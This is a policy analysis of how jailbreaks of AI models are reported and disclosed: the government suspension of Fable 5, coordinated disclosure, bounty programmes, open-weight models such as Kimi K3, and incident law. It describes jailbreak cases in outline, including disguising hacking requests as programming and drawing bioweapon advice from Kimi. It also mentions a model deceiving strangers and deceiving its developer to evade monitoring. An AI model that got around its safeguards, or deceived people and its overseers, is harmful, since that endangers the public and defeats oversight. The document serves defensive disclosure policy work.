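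A court might not uphold the use of those tools. The rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, but someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives only its answers, not the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it a considerable stretch to call this a release, partly because the department has said that potential access to a technology does not count. A company sued over the order on June 23. Anthropic negotiated instead, and its model was available again a week after the suit.

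### The order against the usual steps of disclosure

Amazon's conduct was not necessarily improper. People who find software bugs often involve a coordinator such as CERT/CC as well as the vendor. The coordinator passes on the technical details and allows time for a response. In June, by contrast, officials demanded that Anthropic withdraw its product.

| Usual step | What happened with Fable 5 |
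|---|---|
| The finder tells the developer privately | Amazon reportedly did so, then told the government within two days of the release |
| The developer and any coordinator reproduce the flaw | The NSA and Anthropic each examined the findings, but apparently did not compare results before the order |
| They agree how serious it is | They never publicly agreed |
| An embargo allows time for a fix | About a day passed between Jassy's warning and the order |
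| Someone retests the fix | CAISI tested the new safeguards |
| Other affected developers hear about it | No public sign of this, although rival models could do the same things |
| The public gets an advisory | Anthropic published a summary, but Amazon's report remains secret |

The most damaging omission was that the two sides did not compare results. Anthropic needed to know about anything the NSA had found that it had missed, so that it could fix it. Officials needed to see whether Anthropic was right about the weaker models before restricting one company's product. Both sides had the relevant findings on June 12, and running the same prompts on a few other models would probably have taken hours.

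### The case for acting fast

Waiting quietly for a fix is riskier when the product is a very capable model. Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people, and the technique took little skill. If the technique had unlocked Mythos 5's abilities, attackers could have found thousands of vulnerabilities in the time it normally takes to agree on an embargo, and they would still have known about them after the model was withdrawn. A developer can also switch off a model on its own servers within hours and restore it just as quickly, which a software company can't do with a program already installed on its customers' machines.

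The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* makes a conditional version of this argument: if people could easily jailbreak the safeguards on such a model, the risk could be large enough that governments would intervene in any other technology that posed it.

Officials also did not need to be sure. Suppose, using invented figures, that suspending a model costs $100 million and a major attack would cost $10 billion. Suspension is then worthwhile if it removes more than a 1% chance of such an attack. An official who has just heard a credible warning and can't yet rule out the worst interpretation could reasonably put the chance above 1%.

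However, this argument justifies only a short suspension. The chance of an attack has to be estimated again once somebody has tested whether weaker models can do the same. If they can, the suspension prevents very little. A suspension also does more harm, financial and otherwise, each day it lasts. The order took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to repair important software, and most of them waited two weeks or more to get it back. A suspension of two or three days, with joint testing over the weekend, would have given the government most of the protection it wanted. Lutnick's order had no end date, and the controls lasted 18 days.

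### What a severity scale or escalation rule would have changed

An agreed severity scale would have given the two sides a narrower question to argue about. If the weaker models matched Fable 5, Amazon's finding was informational on the CJS scale. If officials were right that the finding gave access to Mythos 5's full abilities, it belonged at or near the top. Amodei and Bessent would have had to discuss a test result and could have spent less time on whether the company was taking the matter seriously.

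The scale would not have made the government and Anthropic trust each other. Anthropic drafted it after the dispute, and the axis that can end the grading is the one Anthropic had based its defence on. Officials might well have preferred CNAS's proposal, which also counts how many people could reproduce a jailbreak, a measure on which Amazon's technique would have scored high. A scale can settle a dispute only if both sides have accepted it beforehand and trust whoever assigns the grade.

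An escalation rule would have helped even without an agreed grade. The two sides disputed whether Amodei had been unreachable at a wellness retreat, a claim Anthropic calls "absolutely false". If each side had had a list of people it could call at any hour on the other side, it would not have mattered where he was. The rule could also require the government to share the prompts and the model's answers when it first calls. Secrecy is a poor reason to withhold them from the company that runs the model and has to fix it.

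The rule would then set a number of hours for joint testing and list measures the developer could take in the meantime. Fable 5 already passed blocked requests to an older model, so Anthropic could have diverted more requests for a weekend. Because the technique worked by making security work look like ordinary programming, Anthropic would also have had to divert a lot of genuine programming, but people could have kept using Fable 5 for everything else.

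If the two sides still disagreed at the deadline, the government could suspend the model for a few days. To extend the suspension, it would have to give the developer written technical reasons. It could still act first if it feared grave harm. Under these rules, Anthropic would have lost Fable 5 for a weekend and learned by Monday exactly what the NSA thought was wrong with the model.

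## Telling other developers, other agencies and the public

A tester's first report goes to one company, but the flaw may affect several. Two jailbreaks that became public in 2025 worked with almost the same wording on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's service, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). Once the first developer knows about such a flaw, someone has to warn the others and decide when to tell the public and how much detail to give.

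### Getting the report to other developers

The simplest way to tell other developers is for the tester to contact every affected company herself. CAISI has agreements with five large American developers, and AISI added Microsoft to its partners in May 2026, so both already know whom to call at most of the leading companies. But the tester first has to run the attack on other models to find out which are affected. If she developed the attack using one company's classifier scores or design documents, giving it to a rival could also reveal how that company's safeguards work. She can reduce this risk by repeating the attack on the rival's model and reporting only what happened there. An access agreement should say in advance that she may do this.

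A developer that receives a report can also pass it to other developers. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous abilities. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page gives jailbreaks as an example of a vulnerability. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), by the Forum's director, lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By February 2026 the members had exchanged vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*.

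The update gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell whether members share most of their serious jailbreaks or only a few. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much members use the channel. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, although a confidential exchange would be hard for them to see. The agreement is voluntary, and a company that has just fixed a jailbreak may be slow to help its rivals do the same. Companies also have to be careful about what they tell competitors, and Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows.

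The more obvious gap is that SpaceXAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers don't belong to the Forum. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 did badly on FAR.AI's leaderboard, so the company is among those with most to learn from a shared collection. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

A tester who doesn't want to contact every organisation separately can go to a coordinator. FLARE-AI, a reporting form built by Longpre and colleagues, turns one submission into a standard file that other organisations' software can read. The reporter can just download the file, or have FLARE-AI send it to developers, security agencies, incident databases and CERT/CC. If the report names an affected model, the system adds the relevant recipients. It keeps no central store of reports that a hacker could steal. Someone still has to work out which models are affected, and the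 companies still have to act on the reports they receive.

CERT/CC gave companies different amounts of warning about the two 2025 jailbreaks before it published on April 25. It notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on March 6 (50 days before publication), Meta on March 18 (38 days) and X, which it listed as Grok's vendor, on April 8 (17 days). Copilot is on the list of affected services, but Microsoft is not on the list of companies notified.

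Of the seven companies warned, only DeepSeek has a statement on record. It called the problem a traditional jailbreak and denied that it was a flaw in the system's architecture. CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had changed their services to block the jailbreaks, but it did not name them, so a Gemini user can't tell from the note whether Google did anything. CERT/CC considered both jailbreaks low severity on their own, which may explain why the other companies have no statement on record. Even so, a coordinator has no way to make companies respond to its warnings.

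Other government agencies may need to know about a flaw. AISI and its American counterpart agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share research, and when they test together, both learn of any flaw they find. If only one of them has tested a model, its agreement with the developer determines what it can tell the other. An agency that defends hospitals or power stations usually needs to know what attackers can now do, but rarely needs the prompt that makes the model do it.

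### Whether Gold Eagle accepts flaws in AI models

On July 14, 2026, the White House launched a clearinghouse for AI and security called Gold Eagle, according to the National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). It is almost certainly the wrong place to send a jailbreak that affects five companies. The June executive order tells agencies to coordinate scanning for "software vulnerabilities", confirm the results and help distribute patches. The White House (2026) launch statement likewise concerns cyber vulnerabilities, in open-source software and critical infrastructure. AI is involved mainly as the tool for finding them. Neither document mentions jailbreaks or a model's safeguards, and the order covers the testing of frontier models in a separate section.

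Some of what government testers find would still qualify. CAISI's testers, for example, used AI to help find two conventional software vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. The agent hijacking that made those vulnerabilities dangerous would fit much less well, so a clearinghouse that accepted only the software vulnerabilities would have received two bugs that looked harmless.

It is also unclear whether the law on security vulnerabilities covers jailbreaks. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* page cites a statute that defines a security vulnerability as any attribute of hardware, software, process or procedure that could help defeat a security control. A classifier that blocks requests for malware is arguably a security control, and a jailbreak defeats it. But the same page describes CISA's authority to receive such information as relating to critical infrastructure, which may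 not include chatbots.

A tester can take a jailbreak to CERT/CC without going through Gold Eagle, since CERT/CC has already handled jailbreaks. Gold Eagle screens reports and removes duplicates, and those that qualify for coordinated disclosure become cases in VINCE, the online platform run by CERT/CC's parent institute, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). CISA tells people with traditional vulnerabilities to keep using VINCE directly, as the law firm Wiley Rein notes in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

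CERT/CC might not be able to cope with many of them. Katie Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that it can't afford enough analysts to run a programme of Gold Eagle's size. She also warned that a large store of unpatched vulnerabilities is a "juicy target". A store of working jailbreaks could be worse, because a thief might only have to paste in some text to use one.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse designed for AI models. It would notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and start a limited embargo. During the embargo it would help the developers share fixes, for instance by hosting examples that they could all use to train their classifiers. Afterwards it would help the finder publish, and would itself release figures on how often each model was jailbroken, how serious the jailbreaks were, and how long the fixes took. Simultaneous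 notice would have spared X its 33-day delay in 2025.

Meserole argues that strengthening existing channels is faster and more effective than building new institutions. He runs one of those channels, but he is probably right about the speed. Giving CERT/CC a few specialists in AI models would take much less time than persuading every developer to accept a new body. Adding specialists would not fix the problem of companies that don't reply, which a clearinghouse could at least expose by publishing each company's response time.

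### When to publish, and how much

Users read a software advisory to find out that they need to install a patch. People who use a model on the developer's servers have nothing to install, because the developer makes the change for everyone. Other developers can therefore do the most with the technical details, and a tester can share those with them privately, so there is a weaker case for publishing an attack in full than there is with ordinary software.

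Testers have reasons to tell people other than the developer about a flaw. Companies that build products on the model may want to add their own filters or switch suppliers, and lawmakers need to know whether safeguards work. Researchers who design defences need technical detail, though they can often wait for it. Most others need to know only that a flaw existed, how serious it was and how long the developer took to fix it.

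Secrecy also becomes less useful with time, since somebody else may find the same flaw. Suppose there is a 5% chance each week (an invented figure) that an attacker finds it independently. The chance that it has been found is then 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%, after six weeks and about 74% after half a year. The weekly chance is surely higher for a simple trick, so an easily found flaw calls for a shorter embargo than one that took specialists months to develop. But how easily attackers can find a flaw has little to do with how quickly engineers can fix it.

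AISI faced this choice with Boundary Point Jailbreaking, its general attack on well-defended models. It published on February 17, 2026, and described the publication as part of its "responsible disclosure process". It had told the companies whose systems it tested about the attack at least six weeks earlier, and they had reproduced it.

Six weeks is close to the 50 days that CERT/CC gave most companies in 2025, and shorter than the embargo of a few months that was once normal in software. It was sensible to wait for the companies to reproduce the attack before publishing, because this showed that they had understood the report and could test a fix, though not that they had one. A general attack may also work on systems that AISI never tested, and the makers of those systems may have learned of it at the same time as the public. A tester who finds such an attack should warn other likely targets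 during the embargo, even before confirming that they are vulnerable.

CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* aims for the agency, the vendors and the finder to disclose at the same time. When a flaw affects several developers, disclosure then has to wait for the slowest one. If three companies need one, three and twelve weeks to fix the flaw, publishing the attack after three weeks exposes the third company's users, while waiting twelve weeks lets that company delay everyone's disclosure. A compromise would be to set a deadline at the start and, when it arrives, publish the flaw's existence and severity but hold back the details until the last company has finished or stopped making progress.

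How much to publish is a separate choice, and testers and developers have tried at least three forms:

| Form | Example | What outsiders learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report by the tester | AISI on GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks, September 2026 | Which model, how often, and under what conditions | Too much detail can help attackers |
| Summary by the developer | OpenAI and Anthropic on their work with government testers, September 2025 | The kinds of flaw and some of the repairs | The developer chooses what to include |
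| Results without model names | AISI's early test results, May 2024 | How widespread a weakness is | Nobody can tell which product has it |

In 2024 AISI tested five models and did not name them, according to Longterm Wiki's *UK AI Safety Institute renamed to AI Security Institute*. A tester that depends on voluntary access can publish bad results more easily if it leaves out names. But a hospital choosing a chatbot can't use those results, and a company with weak safeguards is under little pressure to improve them.

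AISI now names models regularly, as it did in its 2026 reports on GPT-5.5, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra. Those reports mostly concern what a model can do, or what it does on its own. Publishing such findings is reasonable, since knowing that a model is good at hacking doesn't tell a criminal how to get past its safeguards. For jailbreaks, the tester could publish a short notice naming the model and giving the severity of the flaw and the dates of the report and the fix. The notice would give an attacker almost no help, and the developer would no longer be the only one describing the flaw.

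### Models that anyone can download

All of this assumes that the developer can still change the model. But some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run a copy. On July 16, 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and said it would publish the weights by July 27. British and American testers reported their findings on July 23 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

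The safeguards did not stop Kimi K3 from trying to write exploits or carry out attacks during the tests. On a simulated company network with 32 steps from first access to full compromise, it reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. A separate test of exploit writing had 41 tasks. The most serious result was running code of the model's own choosing on the target, which Kimi K3 never did and the strongest models did in 20 tasks on average.

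If Kimi K3 had been available only on Moonshot's servers, the testers could have reported the weak safeguards privately and given the company a month to add classifiers. But the weights were due out in four days, so keeping quiet for a month would have achieved very little. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot released them. Criminals have no reason to install a later update that makes the model refuse their requests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a later fix can't reach everyone because people can keep and redistribute the old copy, run it where nobody monitors them and often undo its refusal training.

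Private notice is therefore most useful before the weights come out, when the developer can still retrain the model or postpone the release. The joint assessment does not mention whether the testers gave Moonshot such notice. Before release, a developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data. AISI reported in October 2026 that this works well for models that design proteins, but that further training by a user may undo it.

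Agent hijacking is an exception because the user is the victim, so a company that runs Kimi K3 to sort its email will want to install a fix. An embargo gives Moonshot time to prepare one, just as it would for the developers of a web server. Some users will be slow to update, which is a familiar problem in software security.

For misuse, the most useful thing a tester can do after a model's release is tell defenders what attackers now have. Before testing Kimi K3, AISI estimated that the best downloadable models trailed the best closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. A hospital or water company that reads about a closed model's new hacking abilities may therefore have less than half a year before criminals can run something similar without safeguards. Withholding the assessment would have left it less time to prepare.

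### What the law requires

Lawmakers have mostly regulated incidents, which overlap only slightly with the flaws that testers report. Longpre and colleagues define an incident as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation, whereas a flaw may not have hurt anyone yet. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes incident reporting as one-way, typically from a company to an authority after an incident.

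California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident". The term covers four kinds of event, three of which require actual harm: death or injury from a breach of the model's weights, death or injury from a loss of control of the model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

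A jailbreak that AISI finds in a test fits none of these. A behavioural flaw could fit the fourth, but the law excludes deception in an evaluation designed to bring it out. Deception might count if a model unexpectedly deceived its developer during a test of something else. Mythos 5's behaviour in July probably would not, because the model deceived strangers on the internet and nobody was injured.

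New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar to California's law and take effect at the start of 2027. New York's reporting deadline is 72 hours. The version its legislature passed in 2025 also covered a critical failure of technical controls if there was evidence that it increased the risk of critical harm, so a universal jailbreak for biological weapons might well have qualified. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's. Where the New York and Illinois definitions match California's, an ordinary jailbreak found in testing will not be reportable in those states either.

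The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems (Article 73) and of the most capable general-purpose models (Article 55) to report "serious incidents". An incident is serious if a system's malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to harm such as death, serious damage to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A flaw that testers find and the developer fixes before anyone exploits it has not caused such harm. But if a criminal uses the same flaw to shut down a power station, the developer may have to report the incident.

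Legislators could close this gap by requiring developers to report every serious flaw, but developers might then invite fewer testers, since each finding would create a legal duty and a written record. A narrower rule would cover only confirmed, severe flaws that the developer had not fixed by the end of an agreed embargo. Developers that fixed flaws in time would have nothing to report, and testers whose warnings went unanswered would no longer have to rely on persuasion.

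## Reporting flaws without a government agreement

Suppose a graduate student finds a universal jailbreak while experimenting with a chatbot on an ordinary account. She has probably broken the terms of use by asking for forbidden material, whereas a tester at AISI would have had the developer's agreement to the attack in advance. The tester would also already know which engineers to call, but the student may not find anyone at the company whose job is to read her report. If she does, the company may ask her to sign a secrecy agreement that could stop her from ever describing what she found.

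### How many companies accept reports

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examines the published policies of 264 companies. The researchers, at the University of Edinburgh, chose the companies from product lists compiled by the market analysis firm Gartner, because many businesses that advertise AI hardly use it. They searched each company's website, the main bug bounty platforms and the wider web for a policy on reporting flaws, then recorded which AI flaws each policy accepted or excluded. Their data run to August 2025.

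The researchers found no reporting channel at 96 of the companies (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. Only 8% of companies that provide models had no channel, and about half mentioned AI flaws. Among companies selling data science and machine-learning platforms, 68% had no channel, although many of those products are harder for attackers to reach than a public chatbot.

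The companies that did mention AI were much readier to accept some flaws than others:

| Kind of flaw | Companies accepting it | Companies excluding it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data the user should not see | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the model (extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Invented facts (hallucination) | 1 | 6 |

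Only 11 companies said whether they accept jailbreak reports, so the 27% acceptance rate comes from a very small group. Reporters can't tell whether the other companies would accept them. Still, the low rate makes commercial sense, because a stolen model hurts the company and a data leak hurts its customers, while a jailbreak may hurt someone else.

Google said it rejected jailbreaks because they affect only "a user's own session" and because fixing them completely may not be feasible. The first reason doesn't hold for a jailbreak that helps someone make a biological weapon, since the weapon could harm other people, though it is reasonable for one that only makes a chatbot swear. Meta excluded AI problems that nobody could reproduce consistently, which could rule out a serious jailbreak that works only half the time.

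Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 recorded incidents involving companies in their sample. Most concerned unsafe content, but the policies focused on technical vulnerabilities. The version published by USENIX Security, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, takes its title from Google's explanation for handling abuse reports separately.

A company's written policy is only a rough guide to how it will respond to a report, since a company with an elaborate policy may not answer at all and one with only a security email address may answer the same day. Some policies have also changed since August 2025, particularly Anthropic's.

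### What the largest developers offer

By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks and other problems with a model's answers from their disclosure programmes.

| Developer | Where a jailbreak report can go | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
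| OpenAI | Bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks | Accepted applicants only, with a secrecy agreement covering all findings |
| Anthropic, biological | Paid bounty | Accepted applicants only, with secrecy even after a fix |
| Anthropic, cyber | Open programme for Fable 5 | Unpaid, and covers one model |
| Anthropic, other subjects | Email | No published terms specific to jailbreaks |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form | No place to describe the method |
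| Meta | Nothing in its disclosure programme | Jailbreaks excluded |
| SpaceXAI | Email | Jailbreaks excluded from its bounty |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's reporting options. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and can't find out what happened next. On the legal form, the user has to say why the content is unlawful in their country, and Google warns that submitting the form doesn't guarantee any action. Both options are for complaints about a particular answer, so the student would have nowhere to describe her method, the most important part of her report.

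Anthropic's instructions are better but somewhat inconsistent. The company excludes jailbreaks from its ordinary security bounty and asks people to report them by email instead. However, the May 2026 rules for that bounty and Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, give different email addresses. Anthropic also encourages anyone who finds a vulnerability in several companies' services to report it to each of them.

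The student's legal position is also uncertain. Longpre and Appel point out that a company's terms of service may forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, and that a broad reading of those terms could cover honest safety research. Security researchers therefore look for a safe harbour, a company's promise not to take legal action against people who follow its rules. Piao and colleagues found that 67% of the policies that mentioned AI included a safe harbour, compared with only 18% of the others.

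Anthropic's policy includes a safe harbour for research that was, in Anthropic's "sole determination", done in good faith and under the policy's rules. But the policy excludes adversarial testing of models. In the same document, Anthropic invites people to email it jailbreaks, so it seems unlikely to sue someone for doing so. Even so, the student can't be sure the safe harbour covers her. Longpre and Appel want a firmer commitment, under which a company would take no legal action without evidence that the researcher had broken its published rules. The student would then depend less on the company's opinion of her motives.

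Being hired by the developer solves several of these problems. Longpre and Appel place evaluators on a spectrum from a company's own staff, through contractors, to people with no contract. A contractor has permission to attack the model and someone to send the results to, but still has limited influence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that FAR.AI, for example, gets no guarantee that a developer will act on its findings. A contractor also has a commercial reason not to argue too hard with a client. Government testers get similar access without depending on the developer's fee, though they still need its goodwill.

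### Anthropic's closed and open programmes

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) covers universal jailbreaks that get detailed, harmful biological information past its Constitutional Classifiers. A researcher applies, signs a secrecy agreement and receives a set of harmful questions to try. She also gets free access to a test version with the same classifiers as the company's most advanced public model. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are. It grades them by an internal rubric at its own discretion.

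This arrangement gives a private researcher some of what AISI gets, including permission to attack and a clear target. In return, she agrees to confidentiality. She may reveal that the programme exists and that she takes part in it, but without Anthropic's consent she may not discuss any jailbreak outside the programme, even one Anthropic has fixed, or describe the models and safeguards she tested. Anthropic may keep and publish her submissions indefinitely.

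The programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, which Anthropic announced when the model returned in July 2026, has almost the opposite terms. Anyone can submit a report without signing a secrecy agreement, but researchers don't get paid. They may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and they are explicitly free to tell other affected companies.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference better than the severity of the risk does. The US government had just forced Fable 5 offline over a cyber jailbreak, and Anthropic needed to show that it could handle the next one. The timing supports their view. But if a jailbroken model reveals a bug in a web server, the server's maker can issue a patch, and there is no equivalent patch to protect people from a new pathogen. Anthropic therefore has good reason to vet the people who receive its biological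 questions and to keep the answers secret permanently.

That reason covers only the dangerous details. It doesn't explain why a participant needs permission to say, a year after the fix, that she found a universal jailbreak in March and Anthropic blocked it in April. Those facts would help outsiders judge how quickly Anthropic repairs its most important safeguards, without helping anyone grow a pathogen.

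The terms also cause problems if the technique works on another company's model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it legally unclear whether someone who has submitted a jailbreak to OpenAI's or Anthropic's closed programme may report it to a second developer. Anthropic encourages such reports in its general disclosure policy, but the secrecy agreement has no published exception for them. The student would have to ask for consent or risk breaking the agreement, while the second company's users stayed exposed.

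### Two reports that went unanswered

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the safety address of xAI, now SpaceXAI. He included screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received an automated reply and, by his account, nothing else.

Someone at xAI may have read Barton-Cooper's email and fixed the problem without telling him, but he had no way to know, and neither did anyone else who might have wanted to warn the public. A government tester would have had a contact to follow up with. Barton-Cooper could only email the same address again, look for a personal contact, or publish the jailbreak, which would also have given it to attackers.

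He and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may partly explain such silence. They note that OpenAI supported a bill in April 2026 to limit developers' liability for mass harm, though it later retreated. That support shows that liability worries AI companies, but it is little evidence of why xAI was silent, since having too few staff would explain the silence equally well.

Mindgard, a security firm that specialises in testing AI, had a similar experience with Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. In July 2026 its researchers jailbroke Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm and got advice on biological weapons and assassinations. Mindgard emailed Moonshot on July 27 and wrote again a week later. It published its findings on September 12, 47 days after the first email. Moonshot made contact only after the BBC asked it for comment that month, according to bdnews24's *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons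 advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), which summarises the BBC's report.

Moonshot then said that it welcomed outside scrutiny, was reviewing the matter internally and was talking to Mindgard. It also told Mindgard that its models had refused such requests at a high rate in internal tests. That is consistent with the finding, because a model can refuse nearly every plain request for help with a weapon and still comply when a jailbreak is used.

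The danger is harder to assess. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* notes that the researchers did not establish whether the advice would work. Mindgard also sells the kind of testing that found the problem. But Moonshot could not dismiss the answers as useless until it had answered the email and reproduced the jailbreak.

A prompt reply from Moonshot would have helped more with some of Mindgard's findings than with others. Moonshot can't fix the copies of Kimi that people have already downloaded. But Mindgard also believed that hackers could use a jailbroken K2.6 to run code on the computers connected to it and reach the internet from there. If those computers belong to Moonshot, the company can restrict what the model does on them, regardless of who has the weights.

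A journalist's question succeeded after two emails had failed. Relying on press attention is a poor way to handle dangerous flaws, because it favours findings that make a good story. A technical weakness in a classifier might be more serious than a chatbot's statements about assassination and still get no news coverage.

### What AISI and the NCSC advise

The British agencies warned in 2025 that a company can open a channel for jailbreak reports too early. Their joint advice, *From bugs to bypasses*, considers how far the methods of software security, including paid bounties and disclosure programmes, can help with jailbreaks, which the agencies call safeguard bypasses. According to the trade publication Professional Security, the agencies started from the NCSC's existing guidance on vulnerability disclosure and added what AISI had learned from evaluating safeguards and judging a public competition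 to attack AI agents.

Before opening a programme, a company should have sound basic security practices, or it may mishandle the reports it receives. It should also have reviewed its safeguards internally and dealt with the weaknesses it found, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. Otherwise it will pay outsiders to find flaws its own staff could easily have found, and its engineers will spend their time sorting duplicate reports.

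The agencies recommend a clearly defined scope so that participants know what counts as success. They also want reports to be easy to track and reproduce, for example with a unique identifier for each report and tools for copying and sharing an attack.

Anthropic's biological bounty defines its scope clearly, since accepted participants receive the questions a jailbreak has to answer. But the rubric is secret, so participants can't tell how complete an answer has to be to succeed. Google's feedback buttons don't let people track their reports. An email address can meet both standards if someone behind it assigns each report a number and replies, but Barton-Cooper's experience shows that an address alone guarantees little. Longpre and Appel also object to relying on email because it doesn't let people report anonymously and then follow the repair.

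Sorting reports takes a lot of work. The private bounty for Fable 5 drew 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. If a person had spent half an hour on each, reviewing them would have taken 1,000 hours, or about six months of one employee's time. Automated grading would reduce that, and it is useful to know that no attack succeeded. But a small developer with three safety engineers might reasonably prefer that they strengthen the safeguards first.

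That excuse is much weaker for Google, Meta or SpaceXAI, which are all very large companies. Google also already runs reporting programmes for ordinary software flaws, so it has people who know how to sort reports.

The agencies cautioned that having a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. They left open what rewards would attract participants, how public a programme should be, and how companies could work together on attacks that affect several models. Anthropic's later programmes took two different approaches to openness. If Anthropic published how many valid reports each programme received, how long the fixes took and whether any details leaked, other developers could use that evidence to choose between the two designs.

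### What secrecy should cover after a fix

A secrecy agreement protects the public while a flaw is unfixed. The prompts that trigger it should arguably stay secret even after the fix, since they may still work on another company's model or a later version of the same one.

The bounty agreements at OpenAI and Anthropic cover much more than prompts. OpenAI's covers all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications", and neither company sets a date after which participants can speak freely. AISI, by contrast, published Boundary Point Jailbreaking after giving the affected companies at least six weeks' notice. A private researcher who had found the same attack through either bounty would have needed the company's permission to publish, however long she waited, and might also need it before warning a government.

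She could be worse off if the company rejected her report. When OpenAI launched a biological bounty for GPT-5.5, users of the technology forum Hacker News complained that participants would have no recourse if the company rejected a jailbreak, paid nothing and still held the finder to secrecy. A rejection may be correct, since a jailbreak that gets answers to half the questions isn't universal. Such a jailbreak may still be too dangerous to publish in full, but a company that has declined to treat a finding as serious has little reason to stop its finder from describing it in general terms.

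Strict terms may also cause the leaks they are meant to prevent. One Hacker News user who said the work was in their field called signing such an agreement "a lot to ask". Other people who find jailbreaks skip the official programmes and post them on social media. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market. Nobody has measured how many skilled testers stay away, and complaints on a forum are weak evidence of the number. But testers have little incentive to spend months on an attack that earns them neither money nor credit.

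Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower agreement that would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret. Researchers could still describe their work at a high level once the flaw is fixed or a reasonable period has passed, and they could notify governments and any other developer whose models were affected. This would preserve nearly all the protection against attackers. The company would mainly lose control over its reputation, and keeping that control is a poor reason to restrict safety information.

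Anthropic already accepts time limits when it reports flaws to others. Its Claude models find many bugs in other organisations' software, and *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the period before Anthropic discloses serious ones from 90 days to 30, and sets a limit of 45 days for the rest. The new limits apply to reports from January 1, 2027. If a software maker doesn't respond, Anthropic will aim to go to an outside coordinator after 15 days. It will wait 30 days after a patch comes out before publishing the full technical details, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

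On that timetable, Mindgard would have taken its findings to a coordinator on August 11 and published them on August 26, more than two weeks before it actually published. Google's own team of bug hunters, Project Zero, publishes details of a bug 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the maker has fixed it, and plans to cut the wait to 30 days by January 2028.

Anthropic's rule does not generally cover flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic. The difference is partly justified, because Claude's users have no patch to install. But the company shortened its deadlines partly because, when one AI model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Jailbreaks carry a similar risk, since attackers are also looking for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Boko Haram, the Nigerian terrorist group, is reportedly training members to jailbreak chatbots.

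Anthropic could therefore give its bounty participants a version of the terms it sets for software makers. Thirty days after a fix, a participant could publish that the jailbreak existed, how severe it was, and when it was reported and fixed, but not the prompts. If Anthropic hadn't replied within 15 days, the participant could take the report to CERT/CC.
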